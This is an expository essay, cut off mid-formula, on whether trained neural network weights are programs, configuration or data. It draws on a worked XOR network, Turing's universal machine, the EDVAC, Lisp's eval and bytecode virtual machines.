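# Programs, data and neural network weights: whether weights are executable instructions

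## How a trained neural network is stored and run

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer works out in a long series of simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. The result depends on the input and on a large set of fixed numbers, the network's *weights* or *parameters*. An automatic procedure called *training* adjusts these numbers little by little until the function does something useful, such as recognising a face or continuing a sentence. The network's *architecture* is the plan of the arithmetic, which specifies how many layers of steps there are, how large they are and how they connect. People choose the architecture before training, and training does not change it.

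When a company publishes a trained network, nearly all of what it releases is weights, sometimes more than a terabyte of them. The software that uses them can fit on a few pages. Programmers, philosophers and patent judges have all had to ask whether the weights are a program in an unfamiliar notation, which the software runs, or a collection of settings, or plain data.

### Instructions, operands and code

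A processor, the chip that does a computer's work, reads a list of bit patterns from memory and decodes each one to determine which operation to perform next. Each of these patterns is an *instruction*. One instruction makes the processor add, another makes it compare, and another sends it to a different place in the list. An *operand* is a value that an operation works on. When a processor adds 3 and 4, the instruction specifies the addition, and 3 and 4 are the operands. A *program* is a sequence of instructions for carrying out a task. *Data* is whatever the program reads, changes or produces, such as the hours worked and wage rates in a payroll program.

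People usually write *source code*, in a language such as C that they can read and edit, rather than processor instructions. A program called a *compiler* translates the source code into *object code*, the machine-level form that the processor runs. Object code is hard to read, so a programmer who wants a different behaviour edits the source code and compiles it again. Python programs usually skip this step, because another program, the interpreter, reads and runs the code as it goes.

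### What a model release contains

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion weights, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes and noted that Moonshot calls the model "open weight" and avoids the term "open source". A successor followed in November with the same number of weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

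The K3 folder holds 118 files, 96 of which contain the weights. Most of these are about 17 gigabytes. The weights are stored in *tensors*, rectangular blocks of numbers that each have a name and a shape. *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026), a repackaged version of the part of the model that handles text, has 2,573 tensors. The download averages about four and a half bits per weight because Moonshot rounds most weights coarsely to save space. At 16 bits each, the same weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. K3's weight files use the safetensors format, which stores only numbers and their labels, whereas loading some older formats can run code hidden in the file.

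A 7-kilobyte text file stored with these files describes the network's architecture, including its 93 layers and their widths. Without it, the tensors would be blocks of numbers with no stated order of use.

The *inference code* is the ordinary software that reads the weights and carries out the architecture's arithmetic on an input. A release may include some of this code. The loading examples on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page enable an option that lets Python files from the release run on the user's machine. Users can also use a general engine such as vLLM, which serves many models.

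The last part is the *tokenizer*, which splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a whole number. K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. The network receives only these numbers and outputs only a score for each token in the vocabulary. The tokenizer then turns the chosen tokens back into text.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants rights in "this software", a term that covers the weights, configuration files, inference and training code, and documentation. A licensor wants to leave nothing out, so the wording is poor evidence of what each part does when the model runs.

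### Short programs and long files

In 2023 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a C program of about 3,000 bytes that runs GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. The matrix arithmetic takes up about 1,000 of those bytes, the architecture 600, and the code that reads in the weights 300. Most of the rest handles text. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, which take up half a gigabyte at 32 bits each, over 160,000 times the size of the program.

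Carlini shortened his code for fun, and a more readable program is longer. *SimpleLLM*, by the developer naklecha, runs gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with around 120 billion weights, on a single graphics processor. It has 563 lines for the engine, 324 for the model and 92 for the tokenizer. The C program in *llama2.c*, an earlier teaching project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is about as long, at around 973 lines, but runs far smaller networks. These counts slightly understate the code involved, since a short program may rely on large libraries for its matrix arithmetic. Even so, code length hardly depends on the number of weights, and grows when the architecture adds new kinds of step.

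One entry to the International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC) is a tiny program that lets a user chat with Llama 2, a model from Meta, after downloading about 7 gigabytes of weights. To preserve the entry for posterity, the IOCCC judges suggested looking for the smallest model that does something sensible, such as printing "Hello, world!" whatever the user types. Using that model would change what the program does without changing its C code.

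### A network small enough to work by hand

The same thing happens in a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1. It first computes two intermediate values, its *hidden units*:

h1 = max(0, a + b)

h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

The function max(0, x) replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number alone. The output is then a weighted sum of the two:

output = u·h1 + v·h2

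Going from input to output in this way is a *forward pass*. Take u = 1 and v = −2. If both inputs are 0, h1 and h2 are both 0 and so is the output. If exactly one input is 1, then h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and the output is 1. If both are 1, then h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The network therefore gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"). Other values of u and v give other operations:

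| a | b | h1 | h2 | (u, v) = (1, −2): XOR | (u, v) = (1, −1): OR | (u, v) = (0, 1): AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Written as inference code, with all the weights in a list *w*, the network looks like this:

```python
def run(a, b, w):
    h1 = max(0, w[0]*a + w[1]*b + w[2])
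    h2 = max(0, w[3]*a + w[4]*b + w[5])
    return w[6]*h1 + w[7]*h2
```

The weight file for XOR is the list 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2. For OR the last number becomes −1, and for AND the last two become 0 and 1. The third and sixth numbers are *biases*, weights that the code adds instead of multiplying by. Whichever list is loaded, the same code performs six multiplications, five additions and two comparisons with zero, in the same order. Someone who wanted only XOR could write the eight numbers into the code and get a new program that needs only *a* and *b* as input. Computer scientists call this specialisation.

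Two numbers suffice because the output depends only on the sum a + b, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Plotted against that sum, the output is a line that starts at zero, has slope u until the sum reaches 1, and then has slope u + v. XOR needs a line that rises and then falls, which is possible because max(0, x) puts a bend in h2. A network without any bend could produce only a straight line, and no straight line has the values 0, 1 and 0 at those three sums.

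Changing only u and v cannot make the network compute NAND, the operation that gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. The output is u when the inputs sum to 1 and 2u + v when they sum to 2, so some choice of u and v will produce any two values there. But when both inputs are 0, the output is 0 whatever u and v are, and NAND requires 1. With the list 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, the same code computes NAND, because h1 is always 1 and h2 is 1 only when both inputs are 1. A third input would need new code, since the function takes only *a* and *b*. The code will run with any eight numbers, whether or not they match a logical operation. For example, if the first six stay as they were for XOR and the last two are (1, −1.5), halfway between the pairs for OR and XOR, the output is 0.5 when both inputs are 1.

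### How training sets the numbers

Training finds such numbers by repeated correction. Suppose the network starts with the OR pair, (1, −1), but the examples are of XOR. When both inputs are 1, it gives 1 instead of 0, an error of 1. Training can measure how bad the answer is by the square of the error. By calculus, the squared error rises with u at a rate of 2 × error × h1 = 4, and with v at a rate of 2 × error × h2 = 2. Subtracting a tenth of each rate from its weight changes the pair to (0.6, −1.2), which gives the correct output of 0 for this input. But the network now gives 0.6 instead of 1 when only one input is 1, and the same calculation on that example raises u to 0.68. Further rounds through the four examples bring the pair closer and closer to (1, −2), the only pair that gets all of them right, without anyone writing down a rule for XOR. This method is called *gradient descent*.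 In practice it adjusts all the weights together, including the six that stayed fixed here.

Training code can be short too. Karpathy's *microgpt*, from February 2026, is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of network behind most chatbots. The network has 4,192 weights and learns from a list of people's names. Its error starts at about 3.3, the score for guessing at random among 27 symbols. After about a minute on a laptop, the error falls to about 2.4 and the program produces plausible new names. Karpathy describes what larger systems add as "just efficiency". That is true of the core algorithm, but commercial developers also put their models through further rounds of training that the script leaves out.

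### The same arithmetic at full size

A large language model's forward pass begins by looking up a row of weights for each token in the prompt. GPT-2 adds a second row for the token's position in the text, as the code in Baseten's *22,580* shows. The rows then pass through the layers. One part of each layer, *attention*, mixes information between positions. Another part multiplies each row by a block of weights, applies a function similar to max(0, x) and multiplies the result by a second block. This is the same structure as the XOR network, but with thousands of hidden units instead of two. After the last layer, the network has a score for every token in the vocabulary. The code picks one of the high-scoring tokens, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the forward pass again to choose the next.

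Kimi K3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that most of its weights belong to separate blocks, called experts, and only a few of these process any one token. For each token, a layer uses its own weights to compute scores, which it uses to pick 16 of 896 experts. As a result, only about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights are used at a time. The XOR network uses every weight in every run, whereas in K3 the input and some of the weights together determine which other weights the code will use. The procedure for choosing them stays the same.

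Different programs can run the same weights. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's page for K3, the developers of WASTE, a separate inference engine written in C, describe running the full model on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. WASTE keeps the constantly used weights in memory and reads about 17 gigabytes of expert weights from disk for every token, which limits it to roughly one token every three seconds. The developers checked each layer against a reference version in another framework, and the final scores agreed to within four millionths. WASTE also runs a smaller Moonshot model from a different weight file. But its code covers only the two kinds of attention that these networks use, so a model with the more common kind would need new C code, much as a third input would need new code in the example above.

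### The question

There are three views of what the weights are when a computer runs a trained network. One is that they are a *program*, which the inference code carries out much as an interpreter carries out a Python script. Another is that they are *configuration*, stored settings that select among behaviours a fixed system already allows. The third is that they are *data*, numbers that the instructions of the inference code multiply and add, as a payroll program does with wage rates.

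## Stored-program computers: instructions and data in one memory

A *stored-program computer* keeps instructions and data in one memory, usually in the same chips. Both are patterns of bits, and nothing in a pattern marks it as one or the other, so calling the weights data requires some other way to tell the two apart. Some writers conclude that program and data are the same thing, which would make the question about weights meaningless. Whether that follows depends on how instructions came to share a memory with numbers, and on what a machine does with each.

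### Turing's universal machine

The idea of writing a machine's instructions as ordinary symbols is older than the electronic computer. In *On Computable Numbers*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1936) wanted to prove that no mechanical method can solve certain mathematical problems, so he needed an exact definition of a mechanical method. He imagined a machine that scans an endless tape one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. The machine follows a fixed table of rules. Each rule applies to one state and one scanned symbol, and specifies a symbol to print, a move (one square left or right, or none) and the next state.

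One of Turing's examples prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, with a blank square after each. It needs four rules:

| State | Scans | Prints | Moves | Next state | Turing's code for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | blank | 0 | right | q2 | DADDCRDAA |
| q2 | blank | blank | right | q3 | DAADDRDAAA |
| q3 | blank | 1 | right | q4 | DAAADDCCRDAAAA |
| q4 | blank | blank | right | q1 | DAAAADDRDA |

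In the code, a D followed by n As stands for state qn. A D alone is a blank, DC is 0, DCC is 1, and R is a move to the right. The first rule therefore reads DA (state q1), D (blank), DC (print 0), R, DAA (state q2). Turing called each of these coded rules an instruction. The instructions, joined by semicolons, form the machine's *standard description*. Replacing each letter and semicolon with a digit turns the whole machine into a single number, which has 47 digits in this case.

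Turing then designed a *universal machine*, which can do the work of any other. Its tape begins with the other machine's standard description, followed by a double colon. To the right of the double colon it keeps a record of the other machine's tape, with a new entry for every step. In each entry, the code for the current state comes just before the scanned square. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* breaks the work into a cycle, which for the example goes like this:

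1. The universal machine finds the latest entry and marks the state and the scanned symbol. At the start these are DA and D.
2. It compares the marked letters with the opening letters of one instruction after another until it finds a match, here DADDCRDAA.
3. It marks the rest of that instruction: print DC, move R, go to state DAA.
4. If the instruction prints a 0 or a 1, the machine writes that figure out as a result.
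5. It copies the latest entry to the end of the tape with the changes made, erases its marks and starts again. The new entry is DCDAAD: a 0, then state q2, then the blank square that comes next. (Turing's own table leaves off the last D, a slip that the logician Emil Post corrected in 1947.)

The same universal machine behaves differently when its tape holds a different description, much as the XOR network's code did when given a different list of numbers. But the universal machine looks up its next operation in the description, whereas the XOR code performed the same operations whatever the list contained.

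The universal machine does not change the description as it runs. Turing reserved alternate squares of the tape for lasting symbols and used the squares between them for temporary marks, so the machine can write and erase marks beside the letters of the description without changing the letters.

### Orders and numbers in the EDVAC

ENIAC, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945, was the first general-purpose electronic digital computer. Its users set it up for each problem by plugging in cables and turning switches. In *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014), the historians Haigh, Priestley and Rope describe why its designers wanted something simpler. ENIAC's writable electronic memory held only 200 decimal digits, and J. Presper Eckert, one of the designers, estimated that the cables, switches and tables held about 7,000 more digits of program and data.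 Eckert had since invented a much cheaper memory, the mercury delay line, which could hold both the program and the data. The proportion of instructions to data also varied from problem to problem, and with a single memory the designer no longer had to fix it in advance.

In the spring of 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann, who was working with the team, wrote up the plan for ENIAC's successor as the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. He expected the data to need a larger memory than any built before, and the instructions, which he called orders, to take up little of it. Using the same equipment to store both would simplify the machine, but he proposed this cautiously, writing that it was "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ".

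Von Neumann still distinguished orders from numbers inside that organ. Memory consisted of 32-bit words, and one bit in each word marked it as an order or a number. When the machine stored a result, it replaced the whole content of a number word but only the last 13 bits of an order word. Those bits were the *address field*, which specified a place in memory. A program could thus make an order fetch a different number, but it could not turn that order into a jump.

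The address field had to be changeable because the planned machine had no other way to do common tasks such as stepping through a list or choosing between two ways to continue. Suppose a program adds up a hundred wages in locations 500 to 599. One order first fetches the wage at location 500. After each round, the program adds 1 to the address in that order, so the next round fetches the next wage. To choose between two ways to continue, the program used an arithmetic operation to pick one of two addresses, depending on an earlier result, and wrote that address into the address field of a jump.

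Later designers dropped the marker bit, among them von Neumann's own group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In their 1946 report, *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann still required that a machine with a shared memory be able to "in some fashion distinguish a number from an order". Computers came to do this by where they send a word, so the same word can be treated as an instruction or as data. A register in the control unit, the *program counter*, holds the address of the next instruction, and the control unit fetches and decodes whatever word is at that address. When an instruction loads a word for a calculation, the word goes to the arithmetic unit instead, without being decoded.

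With no marker bit, a program could overwrite entire instructions, but programmers soon had less reason to. Machines gained conditional jump instructions, and the Manchester Mark 1 introduced the index register, which lets a program step through a table without changing the instruction that reads it. Programmers have long considered self-modifying code bad practice. System software still needs to be able to write instructions to memory, since a loader has to put a program there before the processor can run it.

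### An overloaded phrase

Von Neumann never used the word "program" in the draft, and Haigh and colleagues could not find the phrase "stored program" in any publication of the 1940s. The earliest use they found is in a 1949 proposal by Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. His team was attaching an electronic memory to a calculator that already had a plug board for up to 60 instructions, and needed a name for the instructions not on the board. The phrase later came to describe a whole class of computers. In the 1970s and 1980s, historians arguing over which machine was the first computer turned it into a "concept" that separated modern computers from their predecessors.

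By then it had collected several meanings. The historian Doron Swade asked computer pioneers and other historians why the stored program mattered, and got a different answer from each, although all agreed that it did. Some people mean a way of programming, some a kind of hardware, and some a practical version of Turing's universal machine. Taken literally, the phrase excludes almost nothing, since any program that a machine can run must be stored somewhere, if only on punched cards. Haigh and colleagues therefore divide the content of the draft into three narrower notions:

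- The *modern code paradigm* concerns programs. A program runs automatically and is a single sequence of instructions in numbered memory locations. Each instruction specifies one of a small set of basic operations. The machine normally carries them out in order, but an instruction can make it jump elsewhere, and the address on which an instruction acts can change during the run.
- The *von Neumann architecture paradigm* concerns the layout of the machine, with memory separate from control and arithmetic, special registers such as the program counter, and one operation at a time.
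- The *EDVAC hardware paradigm* concerns components: large delay-line or tube memories, all-electronic logic, binary numbers and as little special-purpose equipment as possible.

In early 1948 ENIAC's operators converted it to the new style of programming, and that April it ran a program with jumps and other features of modern code. The instructions sat in a memory that the machine could read but not write. Two months later the Baby, a small experimental computer at Manchester, ran a program from writable electronic memory. Both programs consisted of instructions in the same sense, so a program does not need to be alterable by the machine running it to count as a program.

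In *Where Code Comes From*, Haigh and Priestley argue that von Neumann's most important step was to put arithmetic and control into one list of orders. The Harvard Mark I, a relay computer of the early 1940s, read coded orders from a punched tape, but nearly all of them were arithmetical. To repeat a stretch of calculation, the operators glued the ends of the tape together to make a loop. When the loop finished, the machine stopped and someone put in the next tape. On the EDVAC, orders in the same list as the arithmetic would control the repetition and the move to the next part of the program.

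### How much the builders owed to Turing

If the computer is a physical version of Turing's universal machine, it is natural to see treating programs as data as its essence. The philosopher Jack Copeland takes this view in the HuffPost article *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (2013), where he credits Turing with inventing both the universal computer and the stored program. He was answering Moshe Vardi, the editor of a leading computing journal, who had dismissed the claim about the stored program as "simply ahistorical". Haigh (2014) wrote in a column that the broader claim that Turing invented the computer is wrong.

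Most of the documentary evidence supports Haigh. People who built computers in the 1940s hardly mentioned Turing's theory when they discussed their designs. Copeland himself once held that the Manchester Baby owed little to von Neumann's draft, but concluded after further research that its design came directly from von Neumann's reports. In 1947 Turing did describe computers such as the ACE, which he was then designing, as practical versions of the universal machine, but by then he knew the plans for both ENIAC and the EDVAC.

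Von Neumann knew of the universal machine. A typescript of three lectures he gave in 1945 explains it clearly, but he probably gave them after May, when he had already written the draft. In the lectures he moved quickly to other matters and noted that a real computer, unlike Turing's, cannot take forever. The historian Edgar Daylight agrees that the universal machine did not show von Neumann how to design a computer, but he thinks a yes-or-no answer about Turing's influence is too simple, because designers do not write down all their background knowledge. This is a good reason not to conclude too much from a lack of written evidence, but it does not show that Turing's influence was large. According to De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues (2025), in *Martin Davis*, most historians regard Turing as at best one of many contributors to the modern computer.

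Haigh (2013) points out in *'Stored Program Concept' Considered Harmful* that treating instructions as data came to be seen as the computer's key benefit only from the late 1950s, when theoretical computer science was becoming a field of its own. The engineers who first put instructions and data in one memory had wanted to save equipment.

### Is the difference an illusion?

*Universality Is Ubiquitous*, a set of lecture slides by the logician Martin Davis, quotes a passage on Turing's work from his book *The Universal Computer*. Davis wrote that before Turing, people supposed that machine, program and data were entirely separate, and that the universal machine showed that their distinctness "is an illusion". He argued that a Turing machine starts out as a machine, a piece of hardware. Its coded description then functions as a program, because it gives the universal machine its instructions,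 and also as data, because the universal machine handles it as symbols to work on. He gave the practical example of a compiler, which treats the program it translates as data.

An engineer could build any table of rules into hardware or write it on a tape, but in any particular run, some rules are built into the machine and others are written on the tape. The universal machine's own table is built in. If someone wrote it on a tape, another machine with its own built-in table would have to read it.

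It is also correct to treat a program as data, but the two still differ. The universal machine's tape holds the description to the left of the double colon and the running record to the right, both written in the same letters. The machine searches for a matching instruction only in the description and adds new entries only to the running record. The running record is therefore not a program, so a shared alphabet is not enough to make data into one.

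Davis is right that the description plays two roles in a single run. At the level of the universal machine's built-in rules, it is a string of letters to compare and copy, while at the level of the imitated machine it is the list of rules. The letters serve as a program because the matching procedure turns them into actions, not merely because they are symbols on a tape.

In the compiler example, the processor carries out the compiler's instructions while the payroll program is being translated, and carries out the payroll instructions when the firm later runs the result. It doesn't decode a wage rate as an instruction in either run. Even when a program alters itself, an order is data and an instruction at different times. On the EDVAC, an order would have been an operand while the program was adding 1 to the order's address field, and an instruction when the control unit fetched it.

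Davis's argument shows that whether a string of symbols is a program or data depends on what a machine does with it. He may have meant little more than this, since he went on to speak of "fluidity" between the categories. Showing that weights are a program requires a different claim, because the fact that every program can serve as data for some other program does not imply that all data are programs.

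### Keeping code and data apart

Some computers have a *Harvard architecture*, with separate memories for instructions and data. The name comes from the Harvard Mark I, which read its instructions from tape. Small chips in appliances often still use this design. The ATmega328P, the processor on the Arduino Uno, a popular hobby board, has 32 kilobytes of memory for instructions and 2 kilobytes for working data. Programmers who run tiny neural networks on such chips often put the weights in the instruction memory, because the data memory is too small, and use a special instruction to load them from there as numbers. So even on these chips, an item's location does not determine whether it is an instruction or data.

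Larger computers keep everything in one main memory and control what the processor may do with each part. The operating system divides memory into *pages*, typically of 4 kilobytes, and sets permissions for reading, writing and execution. Since the early 2000s, processors in personal computers have been able to block instruction fetches from pages marked non-executable. This feature was added to stop a common attack, in which an intruder sent a program an overlong piece of text containing machine instructions and then made the program jump to them. Instructions and text are both stored as bytes, which made the attack possible, but the processor can block it because fetching an instruction and loading an operand are different operations.

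The same bytes in memory can be data at one time and instructions at another. The JavaScript engine in a web browser, for instance, generates machine instructions as it runs. It writes them into memory as data, and the operating system then has to allow the processor to execute them.

### Where the weights go

An ordinary PC stores the 32-bit weight 1.0 as the four bytes 00 00 80 3F. The first two bytes are also a valid instruction for the PC's processor, which adds one byte from a register to a byte in memory, and the next two are the start of a comparison. The weight's bytes could therefore be executed as code, but only if the program counter pointed to them, and inference code does not jump into the weights. Karpathy's llama2.c requests only read permission for the weight file from the operating system, so an accidental jump into it would stop the program with an error.

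The processor fetches the inference code as instructions and loads the weights as operands. One widely used instruction on Intel and AMD processors multiplies eight pairs of 32-bit numbers and adds the products to eight running totals. Code built on this instruction executes it about 15 million times to run the smallest GPT-2 for one token, each time with different weights. A graphics processor (GPU) works in the same way on a larger scale. It fetches the instructions of small programs called *kernels*, which load the weights into registers and multiply them by values computed from the input. The kernels and the weights may be in the same memory chips.

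The modern code paradigm gives a more detailed test. Weights sit in numbered memory locations, as instructions do, and the machine reads them in a fixed order. But the inference code sets that order, and no weight specifies an operation or a jump. Weights can influence which instructions run when the code compares a result with zero and jumps accordingly. Ordinary data can do the same. For example, a wage rate below the legal minimum might send a payroll program to its error routine.

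Kimi K3 comes closest to an exception, because its weights help choose which experts the code uses. Like changes to the address field on the EDVAC, that choice sets where an instruction finds its numbers, but the instruction still determines what happens to them.

Weights can also be stored inside the code. If a programmer writes the eight XOR numbers into the inference function, the compiler may place some of them in the instructions themselves, and the processor then fetches them with the code. Each of these numbers is an operand, and a different part of the instruction specifies the operation.

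At the hardware level, then, the weights are data. So is a Python script, although people call it a program. When a script runs, the processor fetches the machine code of the Python interpreter, which loads the script as operands and determines from it what to do. The universal machine's built-in rules likewise handle DADDCRDAA as letters. An item can therefore be data for the processor and a program one level up, if the software in between decodes it to choose its operations. Whether inference code does this with weights depends on the software, so we can't tell by tracing the numbers through the chip.

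## Interpreters and virtual machines: when one program's input is another program

People who view weights as a program view inference code as an *interpreter*, a program that reads and runs another program. The interpreter for Lisp, a programming language from the late 1950s, is easy to follow because Lisp programs are written in the same form as the data they work on.

### Programs written as lists

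John McCarthy's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote Lisp for the IBM 704 computer. In *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I* (1960), McCarthy built everything from *S-expressions*. An S-expression is either a single word, such as A or CAR, or a list of S-expressions in brackets, such as (A, (B, C), D). CAR gives the first item of a list, CDR gives the rest, and CONS puts an item at the front.

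A function is also a list. This one takes two lists, X and Y, and puts the first item of X in front of Y:

(LAMBDA, (X, Y), (CONS, (CAR, X), Y))

LAMBDA marks the list as a function. After it come the names of the inputs and the expression to work out.

McCarthy then defined a function, *eval*, that runs such lists. Given the inputs (A, B) and (C, D), eval records that X stands for (A, B) and Y for (C, D). The expression begins with CONS, so eval works out the two parts after it and joins the results. The first part, (CAR, X), begins with CAR, so eval looks up X and takes its first item, A. The second part is the word Y, which eval looks up to get (C, D). Joining them gives (A, C, D). For any list, eval compares the first word with the words it is defined to handle, and the match determines what it does next. Changing CAR to CDR makes eval take the rest of X instead, which gives ((B), C,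 D).

In McCarthy's Lisp, QUOTE prevents an expression from being evaluated. If X stands for (A, B), the value of (CAR, X) is A, but the value of (QUOTE, (CAR, X)) is the two-word list (CAR, X), which a program can take apart like any other list. McCarthy also wrote a function that differentiates expressions written as lists. Given (TIMES, X, (PLUS, X, A), Y), which stands for x(x + a)y, it returns the derivative in the same notation. This function treats PLUS as a symbol to recognise and copy, while a version of eval that supported PLUS and TIMES would treat the same list as instructions to add and multiply.

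McCarthy compared the evaluator with Turing's universal machine. The group translated a variant of it into a program for the 704, and that program served as the Lisp interpreter. Since eval is a function, a programmer can also write it as a Lisp list and give it to another copy of eval. The textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* teaches interpretation this way, and calls an evaluator *metacircular* if it is written in the language it evaluates.

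### Bytecode and virtual machines

Interpreting a program's text directly is slow, so many systems first translate the text into *bytecode*, a compact sequence of small numbers, some of which specify operations. A *virtual machine* is an interpreter that reads bytecode much as a processor reads its own instructions. Java programmers usually distribute their programs as bytecode, so the same file runs on any computer that has a Java virtual machine. The standard Python interpreter also translates a script into bytecode before running it.

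A very small virtual machine is enough for the XOR example. It keeps a pile of numbers and works on the ones at the top:

| Code | What the virtual machine does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Outputs the top number and stops |
| 1 | Puts the next number in the file on the pile |
| 2 | Puts the input *a* on the pile |
| 3 | Puts the input *b* on the pile |
| 4 | Replaces the top two numbers with their sum |
| 5 | Replaces the top two numbers with the lower one minus the upper one |
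| 6 | Replaces the top two numbers with their product |
| 7 | Replaces the top number with zero if it is negative |

For this machine, the following file computes XOR by the same formula as the network:

2 3 4 7 1 2 2 3 4 1 1 5 7 6 5 0

The first four numbers make the machine fetch *a* and *b*, add them and replace a negative result with zero, which gives h1. The next two make it put 2 on the pile, and the next seven make it compute h2. The last three make it multiply h2 by 2, subtract the product from h1 and stop.

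The file contains two 2s in a row. The first is an operand, because it comes right after a 1, and the second is an instruction to fetch *a*.

The network's weight file for XOR was 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2. Like the bytecode, it is a short list of numbers that makes a fixed piece of software compute XOR. But changing the first 4 in the bytecode to a 6 makes the virtual machine multiply *a* by *b* instead of adding them, whereas the network's code adds and multiplies in the same order whatever the weights are. Bytecode can also be any length, so the same virtual machine can run short and long computations. Some bytecode is invalid, such as a file that starts with 4, which causes an error because there is nothing on the pile to add, whereas any eight numbers will run as weights.

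### The same file at different levels

A game written in Java has the same two levels as a Python script, because its bytecode is data for the processor and a program for the virtual machine. There can be more levels. If the Java program is a Lisp interpreter, it reads a Lisp script as data, and the script might read a list of names and sort it. Only the virtual machine's code consists of instructions for the processor, but the bytecode and the Lisp script are each a program for the software that interprets them. The names are not a program at any level, because no software in the chain uses them to select from a table of operations.

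The same file can be instructions in one setting and data in another. In the early 2000s the British company Arm designed processors with a mode called Jazelle, which executed many Java bytecode instructions directly, so on those chips much of a Java program consisted of processor instructions. When someone emails a Java program to a friend, the mail software copies the same bytes without running them. The course notes *Kleene's S-m-n theorem* ask students to analyse the quip "One person's program is another program's data."

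Whether a file is a program is a factual question once we specify what software reads it. A virtual machine's source code contains a table of operations for the numbers in a bytecode file, whereas mail software has no such table for the bytes of an attachment.

### The formal definition

A programming language gives every program p a function, the one that p computes. Write p⟨x⟩ for the result that p should give on the input x according to the rules of the language. A program I is an interpreter for the language if

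I(p, x) = p⟨x⟩

for every program p and every input x. If p never finishes on some input, I must not produce a result there either. McCarthy's condition for the Lisp evaluator has the same two parts: the evaluator and the function must have values for the same inputs, and those values must be equal.

Inference code seems to fit the definition of an interpreter. The code, R, takes a weight file w and an input x, and returns R(w, x). With w fixed, this is a function of x alone, and a different w gives a different function. Let w⟨x⟩ be the result that a network with weights w should give on x. Then R(w, x) = w⟨x⟩ for every w and x, so R is an interpreter and the weights are a program.

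Everyday practice gives this argument some support. One engine can run many weight files, and several engines can run the same file. An engine can also be wrong, so WASTE's developers tested their engine against a reference version, much as they would test a new Python interpreter. The architecture therefore defines w⟨x⟩ independently of what any one engine outputs.

### The number 3 as a program

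The same reasoning would make the number 3 a program. Let multiply(p, x) return p times x, and let p⟨x⟩ be the result of multiplying x by p. Then multiply(3, x) = 3⟨x⟩ for every x, so multiply is an interpreter and 3 is a program for tripling. Here too, the correct answer is independent of any device, since a faulty calculator can get the product wrong. In the payroll example, each wage rate becomes a program that turns hours into pay. The argument applies to any function of two inputs, so if it were sound, the first input of every such function would be a program. Few people would accept this about 3, and if satisfying the equation does not make 3 a program, it does not make weights a program either.

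The form does not even determine which of the two inputs is the program. For any interpreter I(p, x), a programmer can write a function J(x, p) that takes the inputs in the other order and returns the same result. By the same reasoning, x is now the program and p is its input. A list of names that a Python script sorts would be a program that takes Python scripts as input. (People do sometimes call a language model's prompt a program, but for other reasons.)

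A defender of the argument could accept that 3 is a program, since numbers do serve as programs in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that grew out of Turing's work. Mathematicians put all programs in a numbered list, so 3 refers to one of them. But 3 serves as a program there because a universal machine uses the number to find and run that entry in the list, and multiply does not do this. The defender could also say that 3 is a program in a very limited language that can express only multiplication by a number. That position is consistent, but calling the weights a program then means only that the output depends on them, which nobody disputes.

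The objection defeats one argument for the view that weights are a program, but the view could still be right for some reason that does not apply to 3.

### What could separate weights from the number 3

One possible standard is the range of functions that changing p can produce. Changing p in multiply(p, x) gives only straight lines through zero. Changing the eight weights of the XOR network gives far more, including all 16 logical operations on two inputs. For example, the list 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 gives "*a* and not *b*". By this standard, weights resemble Python scripts more than the number 3.

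A plain table can provide the same range, however. Let lookup(t, a, b) return the entry for *a* and *b* in the four-entry table t. The table 0, 1, 1, 0 gives XOR, and the 16 possible tables of zeros and ones give all 16 operations, but most people would call such a table data. Range is not necessary for a language either. A *regular expression* is a pattern for searching text, such as colou?r, which matches both "color" and "colour". Such patterns can do little except find text, but their symbols have fixed meanings that the search software decodes. Range also comes in degrees, so it is more useful for comparing programs with configuration than for drawing a sharp line between them.

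Another candidate is a language in which the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of its parts. In Lisp, (CAR, X) means the first item of X wherever it appears, so a reader can work out what a long list does from its parts, and a programmer can copy a part into another program and know what it will do there. Weights have meanings in a weaker sense. The last weight in the XOR list, −2, makes the code multiply h2 by −2 and add the result to the output. The weight file supplies only the number. The inference code determines what to do with it from its position in the list, and applies the same rule to every list. No single weight stands for "exclusive or". Groups of weights in a large network might still have meanings that people can state in terms of the task, and researchers look for these.

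The clearest difference is that in eval and the virtual machine, the file determines which operation comes next. Inference code has little like this, apart from the comparison in max(0, x) and the choice of experts, which both depend on the input as well as the weights.

Even this difference is less sharp than it looks. Take the formula

s·(a + b) + (1 − s)·(a·b)

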